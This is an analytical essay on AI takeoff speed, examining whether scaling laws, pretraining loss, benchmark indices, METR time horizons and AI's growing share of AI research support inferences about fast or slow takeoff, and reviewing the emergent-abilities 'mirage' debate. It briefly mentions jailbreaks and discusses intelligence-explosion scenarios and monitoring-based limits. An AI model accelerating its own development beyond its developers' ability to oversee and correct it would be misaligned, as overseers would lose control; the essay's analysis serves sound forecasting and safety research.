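# From scaling evidence to takeoff speed: which inferences hold

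## What is takeoff speed, and what evidence is used to predict it?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The term is also commonly used for the period in which AI's effects on the world go from modest to very large. Takeoff speed is how quickly either change happens. The underlying idea, which the statistician I. J. Good described in the 1960s, is that a machine good enough at designing machines could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The question has become more practical since then because AI companies now use their systems to do a growing share of their own research.

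Takeoff speed matters mainly because it affects how much time people have to respond to problems. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, uses the example of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. At present, developers find a jailbreak and fix it in the next version. If AI became vastly more capable within days, they would need to have fixed the important vulnerabilities beforehand.

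Nobody has observed a takeoff, so every estimate of its speed is inferred from other evidence, such as how well models predict text, how they score on tests, and how much of AI research they already do. Much of the disagreement is about whether those inferences are valid. Some of it comes from people using the same word to mean different things, which is easier to clear up.

### Date, speed and continuity

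A timeline is the date by which AI reaches a given level, and it depends heavily on the level chosen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires people to put the machines to use. Many forecasts have moved earlier since, but the 69-year gap within one survey is a good reason to check which level each forecast uses before comparing dates.

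Takeoff speed concerns what happens around and after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most or all human cognitive work). Evidence that AGI is close is not, on its own, evidence that takeoff will be fast. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 can still expect the economy of 2040 to look much like today's, because hospitals, courts and factories change slowly. Someone could also expect AGI only in 2070, but machines far beyond it a week later.

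How soon AGI arrives and how fast takeoff is can still be linked. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, modelled AI progress from investment, hardware and algorithms. Davidson's central guess was that training AGI would take 10^36 arithmetic operations using 2020 algorithms, which gave about a 25% chance of a takeoff lasting under a year. If training took only 10^31 operations, AGI would be easier to build and arrive sooner, and the chance rose to about 40%.

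Continuity is a separate question of whether progress stays on its earlier trend or jumps above it. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures the size of a jump in years of past progress. A single advance equal to ten years of progress at the old rate is a ten-year discontinuity, and much larger jumps seem to be rare in the history of technology.

A made-up example shows that a continuous takeoff can be much faster than a discontinuous one. Suppose we measure takeoff by the share of the economy's cognitive tasks that AI could do. In one world, the share grows by a fifth every month. It was about 2% a year ago, is 20% now, and will reach 100% in just under nine months, along a curve that anyone could have drawn in advance. In another world, the share also starts at 20% but usually rises by only one percentage point a year. After fifteen years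 it reaches 35%, then jumps to 60% in a week when someone finds a better training method. After fifteen more years it reaches 75%, and another discovery takes it to 100%. Each jump equals 25 years of progress at the usual rate, yet this takeoff lasts thirty years, about forty times as long as the smooth one.

CeSIA notes that people often use "fast takeoff" and "discontinuous takeoff" interchangeably. This is a mistake because it turns every argument for smooth progress into an argument for having plenty of time. For a scenario with no sudden kinks, Davidson gave a probability of about 15% to a takeoff in under one year and 60% to one in under five. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this sort of progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the one a millimetre away, but the slope is still steep.

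### Where to start and stop the clock

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* supplied the definition that many later writers start from. The chapter in question, as the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6* describe it, asks how fast a human-level AI might become superintelligent. Bostrom sorts the answers by clock time. In AI Impacts' summary, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. (A takeoff of three weeks has no name.)

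Measuring takeoff speed as the time from "human-level" to "superintelligent" AI is difficult because both endpoints are unclear. AI systems already far exceed people at some tasks and fall short at others, so there may be no particular day on which AI becomes human-level. "Superintelligent" could mean far beyond people as they are now, or far beyond people equipped with the best AI tools of the day, a threshold that keeps rising as the tools improve.

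Davidson measures takeoff from an earlier point, when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to the point when it could do all of them. The full report, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explains that Davidson starts earlier because he thinks the larger disagreement is about the period before human level, when AI is still below human ability overall but already has huge effects. On this measure, Davidson gave a 50% chance that takeoff would take less than three years. When he counted only the tasks involved in AI research, again from 20% to all of them, the probability fell to about 30%. Davidson expected AI to automate its own field ahead of the wider economy, so research would already be moving quickly when AI reached 20% of tasks across the economy. These estimates are from 2023, and Davidson called them "not robust". They show that changing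 which tasks are counted can change the forecast, even when the forecaster and the model stay the same.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test of takeoff speed that needs no threshold for intelligence. Takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, output takes 23 years to double. A "slow" takeoff in this sense would still be the fastest economic change in history, and CeSIA reports that Christiano compares it to the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes the prediction behind this definition, which is that before AI strong enough to make the economy grow by 100% a year, there will be weaker AI that makes it grow by, say, 50%, and the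 gap between them is likely to be years.

World output is useful because statisticians already measure it, but it can mislead. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that if AI drives only a small part of the economy, its growth barely affects total output until shortly before it dominates. In a hypothetical case, the AI-driven part starts at 0.02% of output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Total output then grows by about 3%, 5%, 20% and 142% in successive years. It doubles within a single year before it has ever doubled over four years, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, even though the AI-driven part grew at the same rate throughout.

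Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, separates two hypotheses that people tend to discuss as one. "Sudden emergence" is a jump to AGI, in which an extremely capable system follows a long run of mostly inconsequential ones. "Explosive aftermath" is a sudden transformation of AI's capabilities once AGI exists. According to the wiki page *Sudden emergence*, it is often unclear which of these someone means when they predict a "hard takeoff". Either could happen without the other, since AGI could arrive after years of steady progress and then improve rapidly, or arrive suddenly and then improve slowly.

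In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, Martin and Eth (2021) apply a similar division to the best-known participants in the debate. They read Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, as expecting both a jump around human level and an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research until progress is extremely fast. They read Christiano as expecting the explosion without the jump. The economist Robin Hanson expects neither, but still expects an economy that doubles every few weeks or months. Whether someone believes in an intelligence explosion is therefore a poor guide to whether they expect rapid change.

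Davidson also distinguishes takeoff in capabilities (what AI could do) from takeoff in impact (what it changes). Davidson guessed that AI that does what its developers intend would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do 100%, and that businesses and governments would take about ten years to go from handing over 20% of tasks to handing over more than 95%.

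### What people measure

Pretraining loss is the measure closest to the training process. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers train a language model to predict the next piece of a text, which produces a base model. The loss measures how badly that model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. At every point the model gives each possible next piece a probability, and the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that came next. A model that typically gives the right piece one chance in eight has a loss of about 2.08, and one that typically gives it one chance in four has a loss of about 1.39. Perplexity is the same quantity before taking the logarithm (8 and 4 in these cases), so some writers call the loss log-perplexity.

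Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that the OpenAI team behind the model tracked loss and perplexity rather than task scores, reasoning that a model can predict unseen text well only if it has found structure in the world. It also claims that small improvements in loss can bring disproportionately large changes in what a model does. This second claim is about ability, which loss does not measure, and a software vendor's summary is weak evidence for it.

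Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers, measure ability more directly. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning the best models score so near the top that the test can no longer distinguish between them. A high score can also overstate usefulness. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Notes* that when recent AI agents wrote code changes that passed a well-known coding benchmark's tests, software maintainers would have rejected about half of them.

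One response to saturation is to pool many benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single estimated score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering), the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. Claude Fable 5 reached about 162 in June 2026, with a 90% interval from 159 to 166, a range equal to nearly half a year of progress. An ECI point has no meaning outside the index, so the scores alone don't show whether a rise from 150 to 160 matters as much for research or the economy as a rise from 130 to 140.

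METR's time horizon has a more natural unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. A model's horizon is the length of task it completes with 50% probability. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the METR researchers behind the measure, gives the example of a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since passed. This means that METR's fitted curve gives the model an even chance of success on tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person that long, not that the model can work for nearly five hours. METR first estimated that horizons double every seven months, which is growth of about 3.3-fold a year. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time for more recent models at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

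These measures do not always agree. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI checked four metrics for acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, and one showed none. The test behind that metric allows models only five attempts at a problem and no outside tools.

The remaining evidence concerns AI's part in AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects figures from AI companies. At Anthropic, AI systems' share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with people supervising only at a high level, and by August it did 26%.

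These numbers describe who does the work, but forecasting takeoff also requires an estimate of the research speed-up, which is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than without it. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI, and Thomas Kwa of METR argued that this implies individual researchers are more than twice as productive. An eightfold increase in code might therefore mean little more than a doubling of output per person, and the speed-up for the whole company could be smaller still if its researchers spend their days waiting for experiments to finish.

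### The chain, and how to judge a link

Takeoff forecasts combine these measures into an argument that starts with compute, or effective compute, and ends with changes in the world. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and effective compute also counts improvements in the efficiency of the algorithms.

| Step | What people infer | Evidence they offer | What could break it |
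|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to loss | More training compute will keep lowering the loss at a predictable rate | Scaling laws: fitted formulas for loss as a function of compute, model size or data | Too little data; a formula that fails outside the range of the fit |
| Loss to ability | Models with lower loss will be able to do more, and by a foreseeable amount | Benchmarks, the ECI, time horizons | Abilities that appear abruptly; tests unlike real work |
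| Ability to research speed-up | Models that do research tasks well will make AI research faster | AI's share of code and research work; estimates of researchers' productivity | Tasks that only people can do; time spent checking AI's work |
| Speed-up to self-sustaining acceleration | Faster research produces better AI, which makes research faster again | Estimates of how much progress extra research effort buys | Ideas that get harder to find; limits on compute, data or time |
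| Acceleration to change in the world | Rapidly improving AI will rapidly transform the economy, science or the balance of power | Economic growth, adoption, new discoveries | Slow deployment, physical experiments, regulation |

At the fourth step, an ordinary speed-up would become an intelligence explosion, which Chan and colleagues describe as years of advances compressed into months or less. If better software alone could sustain the acceleration, with no new hardware, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. In models of this feedback loop, the outcome depends on whether each round of improvement adds enough research effort to make up for the next round being harder.

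Few forecasters use every step. Someone who extends the trend in time horizons can ignore loss, and someone who expects AI to stay a research tool may never need the fourth step. But an argument that depends on several steps is less likely to be right than any one of them. If five independent steps each had an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five were right would be 33%. The real steps are not independent, and a conclusion can be true even when one argument for it fails, so the figure only illustrates why finding each step plausible is not enough to be sure of the conclusion.

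Each step gets one of three verdicts. It holds if the evidence supports the conclusion without an added premise, over the range that people have measured. It holds with an added premise if the conclusion also depends on a claim that can be stated and, at least in principle, checked. The conclusion is then no more certain than that claim. It does not hold if the conclusion could easily be false even if all the evidence is true, and the only premise that would make the conclusion follow either contradicts the evidence or assumes the conclusion.

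Time horizons can illustrate all three. If horizons double every three and a half months for a year, it follows by arithmetic that they grow about tenfold over that year. Inferring that they will grow tenfold next year because they did so last year requires the added premise that whatever drove the growth will continue at the same pace. It does not follow that a laboratory whose models have ten times the horizon will do research ten times as fast, because a longer horizon on test tasks doesn't show how much of the laboratory's work resembles those tasks or how much of it consists of waiting.

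Arguments for slow and fast takeoff are held to the same standard, and when one fails, its conclusion is unsupported but not necessarily false. Gradual progress in AI so far doesn't imply a slow takeoff, since in the smooth world described above AI went from doing a fifth of all cognitive tasks to doing all of them in nine months. The argument that takeoff will be fast because AI already writes most of the code at the companies that build it also fails, because it needs evidence that doing more of the work speeds up research and that faster research would keep accelerating.

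## Does a smooth loss curve mean that ability will grow smoothly?

The link from compute to loss is the best-measured step in the chain, but the formula behind the loss curve covers rather little. It therefore gives weak support to conclusions about later steps, though people often use it to draw them. Some infer from the flattening curve that AI is levelling off. Others infer from the curve's smoothness that nothing abrupt is coming, or even that AI cannot accelerate its own development.

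### The formula

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models of many sizes and found that loss fell as a power law in compute, model size and data. In a power law, multiplying compute by a given factor always reduces the loss by the same proportion. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and the exponent for compute was about 0.05.

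Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and added a constant for the part of the loss that no model can remove. In simplified form, with compute as the only input, the result is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is the compute. E is the irreducible loss, which exists because text is partly unpredictable. Even a perfect model cannot reliably predict which name follows "My sister is called". The rest, A × C^(−α), is the reducible loss. A sets its size and α sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69 for their training text, but E depends on the text. OpenAI's recent models have losses below 1 on the company's code, which is much more predictable than prose.

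With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). The next tenfold increase cuts 11% of what remains but takes ten times as much compute. Halving the reducible loss takes about a millionfold increase. The exponent is only a round figure for illustration, since the 2020 paper fitted it without a constant. The 2022 estimates imply an exponent closer to 0.15, or a cut of about 30% for each tenfold increase, which still means steeply diminishing returns to compute.

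A scaling law describes one recipe, meaning one combination of model design, data and training method. Hoffmann and colleagues changed the recipe in their 2022 paper. The advice in its predecessor was to spend most of any extra compute on larger models, but they found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters of DeepMind's earlier Gopher but was trained on more than four times the data. It used about the same compute and reached a lower loss.

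Effective compute accounts for changes in the training recipe. If a new recipe reaches the same loss as the old one with a third of the compute, effective compute has tripled with no new hardware. The conversion is approximate because a recipe can also change the steepness of the loss curve, which makes the multiplier vary with scale.

Developers now use scaling laws mainly for planning. They fit a curve to small training runs, then use it to forecast the loss of a large run before paying for it, or to choose between two training recipes. Many have moved away from the 2022 ratio of data to model size, because a smaller model trained on more data costs less to run after training.

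### A curve in compute and a curve in time

The formula does not include time, so a forecaster also needs a separate estimate of how fast effective compute will grow to predict how fast loss will fall. The same scaling law, with the exponent of 0.05, gives very different rates depending on that estimate. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the reducible loss falls by about 11% a year and halves in six years. If it grows a hundredfold a year, the loss falls by about 21% a year and halves in three years. If it grows tenfold a month, the loss halves in six months.

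The shape of the curve over time can differ too. Suppose that the reducible loss starts at 1.00 and effective compute grows tenfold every year. The loss is 0.89 after one year, 0.79 after two and 0.71 after three, so each year brings a smaller fall than the last. Now suppose that effective compute grows tenfold in the first year, a hundredfold in the second and a thousandfold in the third, perhaps because AI has begun to find better algorithms. The loss falls to 0.89, then 0.71, then 0.50, so each year brings a larger fall than the last, even though returns to compute diminish at the same rate as in the first case.

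People easily confuse the two kinds of curve because published charts often show only one. When OpenAI released the losses of its models in November 2026, it plotted them against dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data but wanted the same losses plotted against training compute. Without that plot, readers can't tell whether a bend in the line comes from more compute or a better training recipe. The line does bend. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. Such a bend is consistent with a scaling law but can't be predicted from one.

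### What loss can forecast

Loss can be forecast very accurately within one training recipe. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's private code from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Private code is good test material because a model cannot have memorised it. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a discussion of that model, quotes a developer's joke that "a model is its monorepo loss", where the monorepo is the single repository that holds the company's code.

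Loss is also informative about ability. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most AI techniques only make use of intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text, so progress in prediction is the thing to watch. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, partly agrees. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

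Within a family of base models, the one with the lower loss is generally more capable, and a developer who keeps to the same recipe can forecast the next model's loss. This holds only within a family because loss depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the pieces that a model predicts. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, and each model's negative log-probabilities for the whole file add up to 900. Loss is the average per piece, so it is 0.90 if the tokenizer cuts the file into 1,000 pieces and 1.00 if it cuts the file into 900. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for the company's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Companies also measure loss on different data, so a lower loss at one company does not mean that its model is better.

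### Diminishing returns in loss and in ability

OpenAI's models show that ability is not a fixed function of pretraining loss. Each further cut in loss takes more compute than the last, but it doesn't follow that each further gain in ability will too, as the argument for a slowdown assumes.

After pretraining, developers train models further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Pretraining loss describes the model before this stage. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures that Kaplan compiled for four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last column adds Epoch AI's public scores.

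| Model | Pretraining loss | ECI, Anthropic's version | ECI, public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points on Anthropic's version of the index and 18 on the public version. OpenAI released them eleven months apart. The best models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year, and at that pace an 18-point gain would have taken three years. The index's method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimates scores from benchmark results without assuming how ability changes with compute, so the comparison is not circular.

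GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores below o1 and o3. It beats GPT-4o, the only other model in the table without reasoning training, as we would expect if lower loss predicts higher scores among models with similar post-training. According to Faisal, Kaplan thinks loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

Two models from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek allow a cleaner comparison because they had the same pretraining. DeepSeek built its reasoning model, R1, on the base model for DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI scores V3, released in December 2024, at 133 and R1, released the following month, at 140.

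Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. The exact share is hard to determine because, as Epoch AI points out, heavier reinforcement learning, more computation at the time of answering and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months. The exact share doesn't affect the argument about diminishing returns, since none of the three shows up in pretraining loss.

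Progress up to the end of 2025 doesn't look like a one-time gain from reasoning training, after which ability would follow loss again. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over that period the public index rose from 126 to 153, and about 11 of those points came in the year after o1. Reinforcement learning may well have diminishing returns too, but a pretraining curve wouldn't show them.

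Even without a second stage of training, it would be hard to infer the gain in ability from the size of a fall in loss. Loss is a logarithm averaged over tokens (the pieces of text that the tokenizer produces), so a small fall can mean a large change in the probability of a whole passage. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. With that fall of 0.15, the newer model gives the actual text of a typical 100-token passage a probability about three million times higher. The newer model is not three million times more able, and some of its mathematical skill must come from training after pretraining. But nobody could have worked out from the 0.15 whether to expect a slightly better assistant or new theorems.

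Diminishing returns in loss therefore do not imply diminishing returns in ability. That inference would hold only if the gains from later training stayed roughly constant, and between 2024 and 2025 they did not.

### A smooth average can hide surprises

A smooth loss curve justifies confidence about its next point, so the loss of a larger model trained with the same recipe is unlikely to surprise its developer. But people who say there will be no surprises usually also mean that the abilities of future models will be foreseeable.

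In February 2025, a forecaster who knew only the pretraining losses would have put GPT-4.5 clearly ahead of o1, and would have had no reason to expect GPT-4o's successors to jump in ability at the same loss. The jump came from a new stage of training, which no curve fitted to the old stage could have predicted. This matters for Pachocki's proposal that AI companies agree on common limits, based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A limit based on loss alone, set at 0.89, would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

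Surprises can also come from within pretraining, because the loss is an average over an enormous number of predictions. Imagine that one token in 10,000 calls for some particular skill, and that a new model's loss on those tokens drops from 5.0 to 0.5. Its probability for the right token has gone from under 1% to about 60%, which is roughly the difference between lacking the skill and having it. The average loss falls by 0.00045, less than a quarter of the tiny range that covers GPT-4o, o1 and o3 in the table. Nobody would notice it on a chart. (Some apparent jumps in ability come instead from tests that give no credit for a nearly right answer, which is a separate problem.)

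The developer quoted in *GPT 4.5* says test loss is predictable, but the intelligence that comes with it arrives in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as responding to OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Ability can still advance without jumps. On the public index, the best score has risen quite steadily since late 2024. But the slope unexpectedly more than doubled, while the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly moved. A smooth loss curve would make an ability predictable if no important new kind of training appeared and someone had already measured how that ability varies with loss. Recent history counts against the first condition, and the second cannot hold for an ability that no model has yet shown.

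### Do scaling laws rule out takeoff?

People who believe in an intelligence explosion often say it hasn't happened yet because AI has not reached the necessary level of ability. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that scaling laws undermine this explanation, because they show a smooth relationship between compute, data and performance over more than six orders of magnitude, with no inflection point and no sign of self-acceleration.

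Self-acceleration would appear in a chart of progress against time, not as an inflection in a scaling law. AI that improved its own algorithms would make effective compute grow faster, so loss would move along the same curve more quickly. In the example above, effective compute grows tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold, and every model sits exactly on the curve. If loss were plotted against physical compute, better algorithms would put new models below the old curve, but this also happens when human researchers find a better recipe, as they did with Chinchilla.

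El Louadi includes a chart of loss from 2012 to 2025, with an unbroken line labelled as the observed trajectory. According to the article, El Louadi calculated that line by applying the power law from the 2020 paper to Epoch AI's data on the growth of training compute. The line therefore shows predicted loss, and it would be straight even if the models' actual loss had departed from the trend. El Louadi takes its straightness as confirmation that progress depends entirely on resources that people control, but the calculation left out anything else that might affect progress.

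Measured losses look different. The most recent point on El Louadi's chart is o3, whose loss is almost the same as that of GPT-4o, released eleven months earlier. El Louadi could not have used these figures, because OpenAI published them a year after the article appeared. They don't refute the scaling law, since OpenAI may not have used much more compute to pretrain the later model. But they show that applying a formula to the industry's compute trend is a poor substitute for measuring the losses.

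El Louadi's other evidence is that annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. El Louadi reads this as diminishing returns to research. The newsletter Understanding AI gives a simpler explanation. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. GPT-4 already scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, leaving about three points to gain regardless of spending. Progress sped up over the same period on the public ECI, which no single test's ceiling dominates.

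El Louadi has better support for saying that no AI system had sustained its own improvement by November 2025, and that people had devised the major advances of the preceding years. This is strong evidence against the view that an intelligence explosion was already under way, but weak evidence about what happens once AI can do most of the research itself, because people who expect an explosion at that point and people who don't would both predict none before then. El Louadi's inference from scaling laws to the impossibility of takeoff does not hold, because it depends on the disputed premise that effective compute cannot grow much faster than it has so far.

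Scaling laws don't support the case for rapid change any more than the case for gradual change. overfeed.news reports that OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities as losses enter a window of about 0.68 to 0.70. A developer that knows the scaling-law constants for its own training recipe can estimate how much compute it needs to reach a loss of 0.70, but it needs separate forecasts of what the model will be able to do at that loss and when it will get there.

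## If sudden jumps in ability depend on the metric, is a fast takeoff ruled out?

A model's loss falls smoothly as its developer adds compute, but its score on a particular task may stay near zero through several model sizes and then rise sharply. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether these jumps are real or come from the way people score the answers. Neither view tells us how fast takeoff would be, mainly because both are about how ability changes with compute rather than over time. It is therefore a mistake to infer, as some people have, that AI won't take us by surprise if the jumps are an illusion, or that it could become superhuman almost overnight if they are real.

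### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argue that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at about 10^23. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better.

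Their most instructive case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10^23 operations, did no better than chance when given a single example. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might explain this. Google later used about eight times as much compute to train PaLM, which had the same basic design and scored well above chance. A lack of improvement as models scale is therefore weak evidence that more compute won't help.

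Wei and colleagues already knew that scoring could hide gradual progress. On six of the tasks with jumps, they found that as small models got bigger, they assigned more probability to the right answers even though their scores stayed flat. But Wei and colleagues thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps, partly because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, where an answer can't be half right.

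### How all-or-nothing scoring produces a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring could explain much more than that. Suppose the correct answer is 30 tokens long, and the test gives a point only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^30.

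| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. At a per-token accuracy of 0.80, the model gets about one answer in 800 completely right. It would probably score zero on a 100-question test and seem to lack an ability that it has in a weak form.

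In general, a model with a loss of ℓ on each token of the answer gets a token right with probability e^(−ℓ). If mistakes are independent, it gets all L tokens right with probability e^(−Lℓ). The longer the answer, the lower the loss has to be before the score rises noticeably above zero, and the more abrupt the rise looks on a chart. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes aren't independent, but the curves from their formula closely resemble the published ones.

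Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in a different way. If a model gives the right option a probability of 24% and a wrong one 26%, it gets no points. If these become 26% and 24%, it gets full marks, although its predictions have hardly changed.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in three ways. They first had four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they scored only exact answers as correct, accuracy jumped with model size if the answer had four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by the number of token changes needed to correct each one, the improvement was smooth. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest model got exact answers more often than chance.

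Next they looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks where many of the jumps had been reported. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed signs of emergence. In a list that Wei had compiled by hand, two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. This is less striking if most tasks used those metrics anyway. When the researchers rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth, the jumps disappeared.

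Finally, they produced sudden jumps in computer vision, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. They trained small networks to reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff, the score jumped as the networks grew. They got a similar result by giving credit only when a network classified several handwritten characters in a row correctly.

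The vision experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities, a caveat that many people who cite the word "mirage" leave out.

### What survives a change of metric

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied that people often want the exact answer. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and it is unclear why 37 should earn partial credit. Wei agreed that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it could predict the exact score, but had seen no substantial evidence that one could. On one task, converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, even the loss had a large kink.

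In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory), the computer scientist Boaz Barak gives the related example of an athlete who jumps a little higher each week, but whose chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises from almost zero to almost certain within a short time. The smooth progress and the sudden success are both real. Barak adds that many real tasks, especially those involving reasoning, require a series of steps to all go right, and that people may not know the steps until someone has solved the task.

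Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, disputed the evidence more directly in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, saying that some jumps remain with continuous metrics or when the model has to make only one prediction. Later work supports this. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracks models' performance on MMLU and a similar Chinese test during training, using accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, the metric that had removed LaMDA's jumps. All three began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a threshold. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp transitions in losses on individual examples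 and in models' internal representations.

Some of the jumps were created by the metric, but others remain when the metric changes. For anyone preparing for a new ability, whether a jump can be predicted matters more than whether it depends on the metric.

### Predicting a jump before it happens

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with pretraining loss on only 18 of them. On the rest, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped, or got worse as loss fell. Small changes to an experiment could also change the trend. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another that formatted the questions differently and offered a different number of answers.

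Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, where they predicted scores on twelve benchmarks directly from training compute. The average error was about two percentage points for models with up to 6.7 times the compute of any used to fit the curves. However, they fitted the curves only to models that already scored at least five points above chance, so their method can predict how an ability will grow once it has appeared, but not when it will appear.

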